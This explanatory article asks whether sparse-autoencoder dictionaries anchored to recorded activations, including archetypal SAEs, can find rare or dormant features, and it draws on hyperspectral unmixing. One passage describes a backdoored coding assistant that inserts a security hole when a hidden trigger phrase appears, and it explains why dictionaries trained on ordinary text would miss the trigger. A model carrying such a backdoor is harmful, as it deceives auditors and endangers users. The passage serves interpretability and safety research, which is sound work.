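# Can interpretability anchored to data find features that rarely or never activate on that data?

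## What does it mean to anchor a dictionary to data, and how can a feature be missing from it?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose how a language model learns, but nobody writes down what it learns, and the result is billions of unlabeled numbers. A common way to make sense of the model is to run it on a large dataset, record the numbers it computes along the way, and fit a list of recurring patterns to the recording. Researchers call this list a dictionary and use it as an inventory of what the model represents.

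A dictionary anchored to data depends on the activations recorded from a dataset, so it may have no entry for a feature that rarely or never activates on that dataset. Some of these gaps are certain because they follow from geometry. Others are only likely, and how likely depends on how rare the feature is and how researchers fit the dictionary.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, an ordered list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. That vector is an activation. (Many image models do the same with small patches of a picture in place of tokens.) A feature is a direction in the space of activations that the model uses to represent one thing, for example that the text is in French, or that the current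 word belongs to a person's name. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions of the features, and f₁, f₂ and so on are their strengths on a given token, then the activation x is a sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

On any one token, most of the strengths are zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take this additive model as their theoretical starting point, but it is an assumption. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a model's representation is curved or spreads over several interacting subspaces.

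The number of features N can be much larger than the number of dimensions d. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in a space of d dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026). Even random directions are usually almost perpendicular when d is large. Their typical overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, according to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which puts it below two per cent at 4,000 dimensions. Representing more features than dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions is called superposition.

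Superposition works as long as few features are active together, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose three arrows of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents a feature. If only one feature is active, with strength t, then measuring the activation along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly, so two dimensions hold three features without loss. But if all three features are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the zero vector, which no decoder can distinguish from an activation with no active features. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) concludes that features that seldom coincide can share space with little loss, while features that often coincide do better with perpendicular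 directions.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition large models contain. One piece of evidence for it is that Claude 3 Sonnet has yielded millions of interpretable features, far more than its activations have dimensions. But Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for neurons that appear to have several unrelated functions. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the cases they sampled, or fewer. If this view is right, researchers could interpret many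 neurons directly and would have less need of a learned dictionary. They would still have to work out what each neuron does, and if they do this from the passages in a dataset that activate it, a neuron that never activates on that dataset gets no label.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

In a real model neither the directions nor the strengths are known in advance. The usual tool for estimating both is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of non-negative numbers z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

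z = σ(W x + b), x̂ = D z + c

Here σ is a simple function that sets negative or small values to zero, and W, b, D and c are numbers that training adjusts. Each column of D is an atom, one direction in the dictionary. Each entry of z belongs to a latent, the unit that says how strongly the SAE uses one atom on this input. Training lowers the following loss:

L = average over recorded activations of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ )

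The squared distance is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The other term is the sum of the entries of z, which penalizes using many atoms, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Atoms normally have a fixed length of one. Barez and colleagues explain that without this constraint, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the atoms to match. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z, while others penalize the number of active latents instead of their size.

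In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, with a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token. They took the activations from a collection of educational web pages, using nine tenths of it for training and one tenth for evaluation.

The data enters training through the average over recorded activations. The derivative of the squared error with respect to atom i is −2zᵢ(x − x̂), so an atom moves only on activations that switch its latent on, and it moves along the reconstruction error x − x̂. A feature that is inactive on every recorded activation contributes nothing to those activations or their reconstruction errors, so training doesn't pull any atom toward it. Random initialisation might point an atom along such a feature by chance,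 but in thousands of dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one.

A dictionary is data-anchored in a loose sense if it is learned entirely from recorded activations. Every ordinary SAE is anchored in this sense, even though its atoms can lie anywhere in activation space.

In the strict sense, anchoring also restricts where atoms can lie. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each atom to be a weighted average of recorded activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. They wanted dictionaries to be stable across training runs. When they trained a standard SAE repeatedly on the same activations of DINOv2, an image model, changing only the random seed, the best-matched atoms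 of different runs had an average similarity of 0.54, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. A version of the archetypal SAE whose atoms may lie a limited distance outside the hull reached 0.93. They also worried that an atom pointing away from all the data might correspond to nothing the model uses. That worry is sensible, but a real feature that the dataset fails to activate could also point away from the data.

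### The same problem in pictures of the ground

Researchers in remote sensing have worked for decades on a very similar problem. A hyperspectral camera records each pixel in hundreds of narrow bands of light instead of three colours. From an aircraft or a satellite, one pixel can cover grass, soil and water, and its spectrum is a blend of theirs. Hyperspectral unmixing is the task of estimating, from the blended pixels, the spectrum of each pure material and its share of each pixel.

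The standard account is the linear mixing model, which Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview*, set out as

y = M·a + noise

where y is the spectrum of one pixel, the columns of M are the spectra of the pure materials, and a lists their abundances, the fractions of the pixel's area that they occupy. Since these are fractions of an area, none is negative and together they sum to one. The pure spectra are the endmembers. A pixel that is half grass, three tenths soil and two tenths water has a spectrum equal to 0.5 times that of grass plus 0.3 times that of soil plus 0.2 times that of water, give or take noise.

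With three endmembers, all noise-free pixels fall inside a triangle whose corners are the endmembers. (With more endmembers, the shape is a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.) A pure pixel, which contains only one material, sits on a corner, so an algorithm can find the endmember by finding the corner. A pixel that lacks one of the three materials sits on the side opposite that material's corner, and enough such pixels also determine the triangle. Highly mixed images are difficult because no pixel comes near a corner or a side. The smallest triangle that fits around such data is smaller than the true one, so its corners don't match the endmembers' spectra.

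| Hyperspectral image | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Pixel: the measured spectrum y | Activation: the recorded vector x |
| Endmember: the spectrum of one pure material | Feature, which an atom is meant to match |
| Abundance: the share of a material in the pixel | Strength of a feature, which a latent is meant to report |
| Pure pixel: only one material present | Activation with only one active feature |

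The match is useful but imperfect. The codes z of an ordinary SAE must be non-negative, but they need not sum to one, since a token can have three strong features or thirty weak ones. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, SpaDE, an SAE designed so that its codes do sum to one. The sum-to-one rule can also fail for pixels. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues point out that a material's brightness varies from pixel to pixel, and the coefficients then stay non-negative but no longer sum to one. The triangle becomes a cone with each endmember along an edge instead of at a corner, which is a better picture of activations.

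A more serious mismatch is that an image has few endmembers and many bands, whereas an SAE can have more features than its activations have dimensions. In the much-studied scene of the Cuprite mineral district, Bioucas-Dias and colleagues had 188 usable bands and estimated that the signal occupied a subspace of only 18 dimensions. With so few materials, and no endmember that is a blend of the others, only one mixture can produce each noise-free pixel. When features outnumber dimensions, many combinations of features can produce the same activation, and only the assumption that few are active at once singles one out. A guarantee proved for unmixing therefore needs a new argument before it can be applied to an SAE.

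In both fields, it is also hard to decide what counts as one thing. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues describe bricks laid on the ground with mortar between them, and observe that whether the mortar should have its own endmember depends on whether anyone needs to measure it. Similarly, a latent in a small SAE dictionary may respond to "bank" in every context, while a larger dictionary has one latent for investment banks and another for river banks. So a feature that seems to be missing may only have been merged with a similar one, which is a much milder fault than having no latent that covers it.

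### Rare, accompanied and dormant features

For a feature with direction w and strength f, the recorded activations in which f is above zero determine what a method that works from the recording can learn about the feature.

A rare feature may be present in very few activations, yet some of those may consist of little besides its contribution, f·w, after subtracting the average activation. Base64, which encodes a file as a long run of letters and digits, is a plausible example from language models. Few web pages contain it, but on a page that does, the model may process hundreds of tokens in a row with little else to represent. The counterpart in an image is a mineral that covers only a handful of pixels but covers them completely.

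Other features never occur alone. A sarcastic token, for example, also belongs to a word, a sentence and a topic. Such a feature can be common, and whether a method can find it depends mostly on whether the accompanying features vary. If sarcasm appears in both a film review and a political argument, a method can use that variation to help separate sarcasm from topic. If a feature always occurred with the same other feature in the same proportion, the recorded activations would contain only the sum of the two directions, and nobody could tell from activations alone that there were two features. Barez and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, called feature absorption. The property "starts with S" only ever occurs in particular words, and an SAE can include part of its direction in the atom for the word "short". The latent for "starts with S" then stays off on "short", when it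 should be on.

If f is zero on every recorded activation, the feature is dormant on that dataset, even if it is often active on another. A model that has learned Welsh presumably has features for Welsh grammar, and a collection of English pages may activate none of them. A dataset's description is only a rough guide to which features are dormant on it. He and colleagues trained their SAEs on educational web pages and still found latents that steer Qwen3 models toward refusing a user's request, which one wouldn't expect from such pages. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists texts on which interpretability methods still need to be tested, and features for these texts are more likely to be missing. The list includes gibberish, jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get round a model's safeguards) and glitch tokens (odd strings that trigger strange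 behaviour).

Dormant features are hard to detect from the dictionary's own statistics. The opposite fault, a dead latent, is easy to detect because the SAE has an atom that it never or almost never uses. Engineers can count activations and flag, for example, every latent that is active less than 0.01% of the time. Barez and colleagues report that dead latents can make up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned SAE. A dormant feature, however, may have no latent to count. Reconstruction error doesn't help either. An evaluation set from the same source as the training set, like the one He and colleagues used, will probably lack the same features, so a dictionary can reconstruct every activation in it perfectly without an atom for any of them.

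Anyone who suspects that a dictionary is missing features for Welsh grammar can add Welsh text to the data, but safety researchers worry about features they would not know to look for. The standard example is a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a prompt contains a certain five-token phrase, and then insert a security hole. It would look normal on any test set without the phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases of that length, too many for testers to find the right one by trying them in turn.

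Looking inside the model ought to help, because the weights contain the machinery for recognising the trigger even if the trigger never appears. But if the trigger's feature is dormant on trigger-free text, a dictionary trained on that text will miss the backdoor, just as the test set does. Experiments on backdoored models could test whether the feature is really dormant or leaves a faint trace in ordinary activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoid the problem by comparing each neuron in a deliberately backdoored model with the same neuron in the original and looking for the hidden behaviour in the weights.

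A backdoor may also have parts that are not dormant. The assistant in the example needs something that recognises the phrase and something that produces insecure code. Insecure code is common on the web, so a dictionary could well contain an atom for it. An auditor who found that atom would learn that the model can represent insecure code, which is true of almost any model trained on web text, but would learn nothing about the phrase that makes this model write it.

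## Which features does the convex hull constraint rule out?

An archetypal SAE must build its atoms from recorded activations, which limits the directions they can point in. How tight this limit is depends largely on whether the activations share an offset from the origin, which is somewhat unclear from the published experiments.

### How recorded activations become atoms

Fel and colleagues stack the n recorded activations as the rows of a matrix A and define the dictionary as

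D = W A

Each row of D is an atom, and the matching row of W holds its n weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, so W is row-stochastic. For example, if the activations are (4, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the atom (2.75, 1.75), which lies inside the triangle whose corners are the three activations. Training adjusts the weights and the encoder but leaves the activations fixed.

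The SAE rebuilds activations by multiplying its codes Z by the atoms D, which gives ZD = (ZW)A. Since neither Z nor W has negative entries, every reconstruction is a sum of recorded activations with non-negative weights, but those weights no longer have to sum to one. For example, a code of 2 turns the atom above into (5.5, 3.5), well outside the triangle. The set of all such sums is the conic hull, or cone, of the data, which consists of every ray from the origin through the convex hull.

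The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. *Consistency of archetypal analysis* (Osting, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the original method as a search for a few points in the data's convex hull whose own hull comes as close as possible to all the data. When the search is for more than one point, some optimal set always lies on the boundary of the data's hull. Classical archetypes therefore tend to be extreme examples, and a few outliers can shift them. This sensitivity to outliers is a drawback when summarizing a dataset but would be useful when searching for rare features.

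### Which directions are out of reach

A code's coefficients can stretch or shrink an atom, and the implementation that Fel and colleagues print in their paper doesn't fix the atoms' length, so only an atom's direction matters. An atom can match a feature's direction w if w lies in the cone. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result, w lies outside the cone if and only if there is a vector u with u·a ≥ 0 for every recorded activation a, and u·w < 0. Geometrically, u defines a flat boundary through the origin, with all the data on one side or touching it, and the feature on the other side.

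Fel and colleagues prove a different limit, which concerns rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix:

rank(D) ≤ rank(A) ≤ d

If all the activations lay in one plane through the origin, all the atoms would too, and no atom could match a feature that points out of the plane. This would matter for an auditor with 500 activations from a model with 4,000 dimensions. But Fel and colleagues had over 250 million activations from DINOv2, each with 768 dimensions, which almost certainly span the whole space. The bound then limits the rank to at most 768, which is true of any dictionary in 768 dimensions. The bound doesn't exclude dormant features either, because when a model has more features than dimensions, the active features can span the space by themselves, and a dormant feature's direction then lies in that span.

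### A companion that never changes

A small calculation, which is not in Fel and colleagues' paper, shows when the hull does harm. Let f and g be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that every recorded activation is a blend of the two,

a = s·f + (1 − s)·g

where the share s of f is never greater than r. Averaging such blends gives another blend whose share is also at most r. So the best available atom for f is the activation with s = r, and it misses f by an angle of arctan((1 − r)/r). For r = 0.8 that is 14°, and for r = 0.5 it is 45°.

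Now suppose that f appears with 100 different companions, all perpendicular to f and to each other, and has the share r each time. Each activation is as mixed as before, but an atom that averages over all 100 companions keeps f's full share, while the companions' combined part shrinks by a factor of √100 = 10. The miss falls to arctan((1 − r)/(10r)).

| Largest share of f | Same companion every time | 100 different companions |
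|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14° | 1° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 6° |
| 0.1 | 84° | 42° |

Mixing alone is thus fairly harmless unless the feature is weak. A constant companion is much worse, because no amount of averaging removes it.

An atom that is half companion could also pass for the real feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts atoms from two SAEs as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) An atom 45° away from the real feature has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with it, just enough for a match.

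Features in DINOv2 seem to usually appear together with others. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms on the model and found three latents that are active across the whole dataset. They encode whether a patch lies toward the left, the right or the bottom of the picture. The same study proposes that each activation is a sum of several blends, so that a patch might be a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. If so, the activation for a rabbit patch always includes other features as well. Most of these other features vary, since one rabbit may be brown and another white, so averaging over rabbit patches can weaken them.

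Averaging cannot remove the part that all activations have in common. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measured this part indirectly by grouping activations into clusters and comparing the clusters' averages with one another. If the activations had no common offset, the cosine similarities between these averages should have a mean of about zero. The mean was 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and subtracting the overall average first reduced it to almost exactly zero. These similarities imply that the typical cluster average is tilted toward the common direction by about 33° in DINOv2 and 37° in Pythia-160m, so an atom placed there would miss the cluster's distinctive direction by the same angle.

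The convex hull constraint allows any feature that appears alone in at least one activation. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hull excludes pure atoms in families of related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear under fruit, because any blend of activations picks up traces of the siblings. The paper presents this argument as a heuristic, and it fails for small families in the paper's own synthetic data, where each member of a family is active with probability 0.3, independently of the others. In a family of eight, about one activation in 40 contains a given member and no other, and that activation is exactly the direction the heuristic rules out. In a family of 64, such activations practically never occur, so the argument is more plausible.

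Zhang and colleagues also report that an archetypal SAE collapsed on Pythia-160m, with the same latent strongest for every member of a word family. An offset shared by all the atoms could produce that result, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### What changes when the average is subtracted

Subtracting the average activation from all activations is called centring, and it completely removes a companion whose strength is constant. (It would not rescue the two-vector example, where g weakens whenever f strengthens. The centred activations there all lie along f − g, which is 45° from f.)

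If the activations are centred and span the space, the convex hull constraint rules out no direction. The average of centred activations is the origin, so the origin lies inside the hull, and a short enough atom in any direction the activations span also fits inside. A large code makes up for the atom's short length. In practice, some directions may still be hard to learn, because training may have to find a blend of many activations that almost cancel.

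It is unclear which case applies to the published results. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized their data, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. But Brzozowski and Chung found that neither the public notebook nor the software library standardizes the data, either before clustering or during training.

One of the original results is consistent with the uncentred case. Fel and colleagues report the stable rank of each dictionary, which measures how evenly its atoms spread over different directions. It was 141.6 for a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest codes, and 5.89 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, whose atoms may lie slightly outside the hull. One divided by the stable rank is the share of the atoms' total squared length that lies along their single most common direction. This share was 0.7% for TopK and 17% for the archetypal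 dictionary. Fel and colleagues interpret the low stable rank as a sign of meaningful structure, but a common offset in all the atoms or a large group of similar atoms would also lower it.

Centring makes little practical difference for a dormant feature. Without it, the hull may exclude the feature's direction. If every activation has a positive component along the offset, no atom can have a negative one, and this alone rules out half of all directions. With centring, the direction is allowed, but no recorded activation moves an atom toward it during training, just as in an ordinary SAE. The features that the constraint itself can make training miss are those that occur in the data, but always alongside the same other features.

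### Averages of thousands of activations

An archetypal SAE trained on 250 million activations would need 250 million weights for each atom, which is impractical. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a much smaller matrix C and train D = WC. They make C with k-means, an algorithm that sorts the activations into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, the centroid. They use 32,000 centroids, so each one represents about 7,800 activations on average.

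If ten of the activations in a cluster of that size contain a rare feature, the centroid contains the feature at about 1/780 of its strength in those ten, and the other 7,790 activations almost entirely determine the centroid's position. The hull of the centroids is also smaller than the hull of the activations, because averages are less extreme than the activations they average. In the two-vector example with r = 0.8, the best single activation is 14° from f. If one cluster contains activations with shares spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, its centroid has a share of 0.4 and is 56° from f.

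Ten activations can get their own centroid, but only if they are far from everything else. K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance between activations and their centroids, and splitting a cluster of thousands usually reduces that total more than giving a centroid to ten activations that are only slightly unusual. A rare feature may therefore get its own centroid if it is strong, but will probably be averaged in with other activations if it is faint.

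Fel and colleagues compared k-means with four alternatives on DINOv2, using an archetypal SAE without relaxation, and k-means performed best. They write that it captures the data's "most frequent patterns". One alternative looks for outliers by comparing points with their neighbours, which the paper says helps to remove rare or extreme cases. Another looks for outliers by measuring how easily random cuts isolate each point. A third draws a boundary around the dense regions and, according to the paper, filters out outliers. Only the fourth was meant to keep extreme points. It computed the convex hull after reducing the data to ten dimensions, so it could find only points that were extreme in those ten. Fel and colleagues prove that the extreme points of A would preserve the whole hull, but finding them in 768 dimensions is intractable, so they added the relaxation to compensate.

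A larger C reduces the averaging but doesn't eliminate it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* trained its archetypal SAE with 128,000 centroids for 1.4 million images of 261 tokens each, or about 2,900 activations per centroid, before counting altered copies of the images. The share of variance that the SAE explained, over 88% with only eight active latents per token, doesn't show whether it found rare features. A feature present in ten of the 365 million activations contributes almost nothing to the variance, so the share would be almost the same with or without an atom for it.

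The constraint does allow some quite specific features. The relaxed archetypal SAE in the original paper has one latent that activates on barbers but not on their customers, and another that activates on the shadows of dogs. Both are narrow by human standards, but the training set, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million photographs and may well contain hundreds of examples of each.

### What the benchmarks can detect

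On paper, anchoring brings large gains at almost no cost. These are Fel and colleagues' results for DINOv2:

| Measure | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Stability between training runs | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| OOD score (lower means closer to the data) | 0.551 | 0.060 |
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| Identifiability accuracy | 0.814 | 0.945 |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is one minus the average cosine similarity between each atom in the dictionary and the recorded activation most similar to it. A dictionary of atoms copied straight from the data gets zero, the best possible score, even if it is useless. Fel and colleagues point out that some older methods achieve this by selecting data points as atoms. Algorithms that search hyperspectral images for pure pixels work the same way. An archetypal SAE has an advantage on this score because its atoms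 are blends of data by design.

The score can also penalize a correct atom. In the two-vector example with r = 0.5, an atom that matches f exactly has an OOD score of 0.29, because the nearest activation is 45° away. An atom equal to that activation scores zero, although half of it is g. The bias is stronger for a dormant feature, because a perfect atom might have no similar activation in the data.

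The identifiability benchmark is more informative because the right answer is known. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of synthetic images, each from its own stock of 9 to 20 objects, such as gems, birds or playing cards. Every image is a collage of four objects. They trained each SAE on 2,000 pooled activations, one per image, and gave it as many atoms as there were objects. For each object, they chose the latent and threshold that best predicted whether the object appeared in an image, then tested this on another 2,000 images. The strict archetypal SAE averaged 0.948 accuracy, slightly better than the relaxed one.

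This is evidence that an anchored dictionary can separate mixed objects. The strict version did well even though every image contains more than one object, which makes each activation a mixture. But the objects that appear together change from image to image, which is the easy case in the calculation above. The objects also aren't rare, since each appears in at least a fifth of the images in its set if they are drawn evenly.

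Accuracy would be a poor measure for rare objects in any case. With 20 objects and four per image, a latent that is never active correctly predicts an object's absence in 80% of images. If an object appeared in only 1% of images, the same latent would be 99% accurate.

The remaining benchmark, on plausibility, compares atoms with the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. ImageNet has over a thousand pictures per class on average, so this benchmark doesn't test rare features either. None of the three measures includes a feature absent from the training data.

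### Is the constraint the source of the stability?

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint does not produce the stability in the table. Training starts with W set to the identity matrix, so each atom begins as one centroid, and runs that share centroids begin with identical dictionaries. Their agreement at the end may be left over from that shared start. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points grow more alike during training. Only stabilization would suggest that the data leads independent runs to the same dictionary.

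To separate the two, they initialized an ordinary TopK SAE's dictionary with the same centroids and trained it without any constraint. The distance below is the average of one minus the cosine similarity between paired atoms from two runs, using the pairing that makes this average smallest, so lower means more stable.

| Condition | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: R² | Pythia-160m: distance | Pythia-160m: R² |
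|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, centroid start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary SAE, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The archetypal SAE was more stable than an ordinary SAE with a random start, as Fel and colleagues had found. But the ordinary SAE with the centroid start was the most stable, and it reconstructed the activations better than the archetypal SAE did. On Pythia-160m, the archetypal SAE left 24% of the variance unexplained, nearly four times as much as the ordinary SAE with a random start.

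Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations for this comparison, so the average of the centroids, weighted by cluster size, is the origin. The hull should therefore allow every direction that the centroids span, which makes forbidden directions an unlikely cause of the poor reconstruction. Training probably failed to find the combinations of centroids that would have reconstructed the activations better. If so, an archetypal SAE can miss features that its constraint permits.

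In another experiment on Pythia-160m, the archetypal SAE also started from random weights. Over 50 million tokens, the distance from atoms in one run's dictionary to the nearest atom in the other's fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. The archetypal runs therefore converged, but less than ordinary, unconstrained SAEs with random starts, which reached 0.17. The comparison may not be quite even, because random weights spread over 4,096 centroids would produce atoms close to the overall average, which is a poor starting point regardless of how the constraint affects training later.

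The original paper also has a theoretical argument for stability, but it is weak. Fel and colleagues prove that if two datasets differ by at most ε, archetypal dictionaries built from them differ by at most √k·ε + 2√k·‖A‖, where k is the number of atoms and ‖A‖ is the overall size of the smaller dataset, A. The second term doesn't shrink with ε, and it is as large as the sum of the maximum sizes of two archetypal dictionaries built from A. The bound would therefore hold even if two runs on identical data produced dictionaries with nothing in common.

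Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. The image experiment used only pictures of rabbits, and the language experiments used one layer of one small model. They took their settings from the original code without trying others, and they note that longer training might change the order of the results. They leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, such as atoms that are easier to interpret because they are blends of real examples. They did not run the identifiability benchmark, so their results don't show whether a centroid start alone would raise an ordinary SAE's score from 0.81 to 0.95. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

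Still, the ablation is convincing on its main point, that shared centroids can produce the reported kind of stability without the constraint. Someone who wants repeatable dictionaries can initialize an ordinary SAE with shared centroids and let the atoms leave the hull. The centroids will underrepresent rare activations, but the atoms can move toward those activations during training.

Repeatability is a poor guide to whether rare features are present. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, differing only in random seed. Atoms that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, while atoms that reappeared in at most 5% were active on 0.18%. The unstable atoms contributed much less to reconstruction, but they occupied largely the same subspace in different runs, so they were not pure noise. Keeping only the stable atoms would therefore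 tend to discard the rarer ones. Two runs that start from the same centroids can also agree almost perfectly while both lack the same feature.

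## How did hyperspectral methods cope when every pixel was mixed?

An archetypal SAE averages recorded activations, so the data limit how pure its atoms can be. Remote sensing researchers face the same problem when every pixel in an image is a mixture, and they have tested their methods on simulated images whose endmembers they know exactly.

### Picking out the purest pixels

According to Bioucas-Dias and colleagues, the methods probably used most often assume that the image contains at least one pure pixel of each material. The endmembers are then already in the data, and an algorithm only has to pick them out.

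One such algorithm, N-FINDR, looks for the N pixels that form the largest simplex, where N is the number of endmembers:

1. Reduce every pixel to N − 1 coordinates, which is enough because a simplex with N corners has N − 1 dimensions.
2. Pick N pixels as provisional corners m₁, …, m_N and compute the volume V = |det(m₂ − m₁, …, m_N − m₁)| / (N − 1)!
3. Swap one corner for another pixel, and keep the swap if V grows.
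4. Continue until no swap makes V larger.

This works because all noise-free pixels lie inside the true simplex, so no set of pixels can form a larger one. If the image has a pure pixel of each material, those pixels form that simplex.

Vertex component analysis (VCA) finds the corners one at a time. It measures how far each pixel extends along some direction and takes the most extreme pixel as an endmember. It then repeats this along a new direction, perpendicular to all the endmembers found so far, until it has N endmembers. This works because the most extreme point of a simplex along almost any direction is a corner. The endmembers already found have no extent along the new direction, so VCA doesn't pick them twice.

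Both algorithms return pixels from the image, so they cannot return a pure spectrum that the image lacks. Suppose an image has three materials, and the purest pixel of each is 80% that material and 10% each of the other two. The triangle these three pixels form has only 49% of the area of the triangle formed by the pure spectra. An archetypal SAE has more freedom because its atoms can be averages of many data points, but if no pixel is more than 80% grass, no average of pixels is either.

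### Drawing the smallest simplex around the data

In 1994, Craig proposed the opposite approach of finding the smallest simplex that encloses all the pixels and taking its corners as the endmembers. These corners can lie outside the convex hull of the data, so the image doesn't need to contain a pure pixel.

Pixels that lack one material lie on the sides of the triangle, and they can be used to locate its corners. Two pixels on a side determine its line, and the lines along two sides meet at a corner even if no pixel is near it. *A Fast Hyperplane-Based Minimum-Volume Enclosing Simplex Algorithm for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Chi and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in an algorithm called HyperCSI. For N materials, HyperCSI starts from N fairly pure pixels and marks off a region around each. To estimate a face of the simplex, it takes one pixel from each of N − 1 regions, as close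 to that face as possible, and fits a flat surface through them. The N surfaces intersect at the corners. The estimate uses N(N − 1) pixels in total, or 90 for ten materials, and none has to be pure.

Other algorithms minimize the volume of the simplex directly. This is harder than choosing among pixels, because finding the true minimum is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. Practical algorithms find approximate solutions, and some let a few noisy pixels fall outside the simplex.

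### Four levels of mixing

Bioucas-Dias and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated images with 5,000 pixels and five endmembers from a library of measured mineral spectra. The signal-to-noise ratio was 30 decibels, which means that the signal had 1,000 times the power of the noise. N-FINDR and VCA represented the pure-pixel approach, and MVC-NMF and SISAL the minimum-volume approach. The comparison gives its results as plots and verbal judgements:

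| Simulated image | N-FINDR and VCA | MVC-NMF and SISAL |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pixels present | Very good | Very good |
| No pure pixels, abundances spread evenly | Degraded | Good |
| No abundance above 0.8 | Significantly degraded | Good |
| Highly mixed | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

This pattern arises because nearly pure pixels are much rarer than pixels that almost entirely lack a material. When the abundances of five materials are spread evenly over the simplex, the chance that a given material makes up more than a fraction x of a pixel is (1 − x)⁴. Among 5,000 pixels, the purest one for that material typically contains a little under 90% of it, which is already enough to cause a noticeable error in N-FINDR and VCA. But about 200 of the pixels contain less than 1% of the material, and these lie almost exactly on the face opposite its corner. Removing every pixel with an abundance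 above 0.8 cuts off more of the corners but leaves most of the pixels near the faces, so the minimum-volume methods still work.

In the highly mixed image, the abundances came from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random fractions that sum to one, with its concentration parameter set to 10. If that value applied to each of the five materials, a given material's share would range from roughly 5% to 43% across the 5,000 pixels. No pixel would then be nearly pure or nearly free of any material, so neither approach would have the pixels it needs.

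The remaining option is to assume more about how the abundances are distributed. One statistical method, DECA, models them as a blend of Dirichlet distributions and estimates the endmembers together with those distributions. On a simulated, highly mixed image with 10,000 pixels and three endmembers, it gave useful estimates where five geometric methods did poorly. The test favoured DECA because the simulated abundances also followed a blend of two Dirichlet distributions. On part of the real Cuprite scene, Bioucas-Dias and colleagues judged DECA's results similar to or better than those of the geometric methods, but acknowledged that the true endmembers there are uncertain.

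### How large are the errors?

Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, provide error figures for simulated images, again at 30 decibels. One image has nine endmembers and contains pure pixels. Another has six endmembers and no pure pixels, and its description mentions only two pixels on the faces of the simplex. The error is the average angle between the true spectra and the estimated ones, over ten runs:

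| Method | Approach | Image with pure pixels | Image without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiVM | Largest simplex of pixels | 0.45° | 7.09° |
| VCA | Most extreme pixels | 0.53° | 4.70° |
| SISAL | Smallest enclosing simplex | 9.26° | 2.32° |
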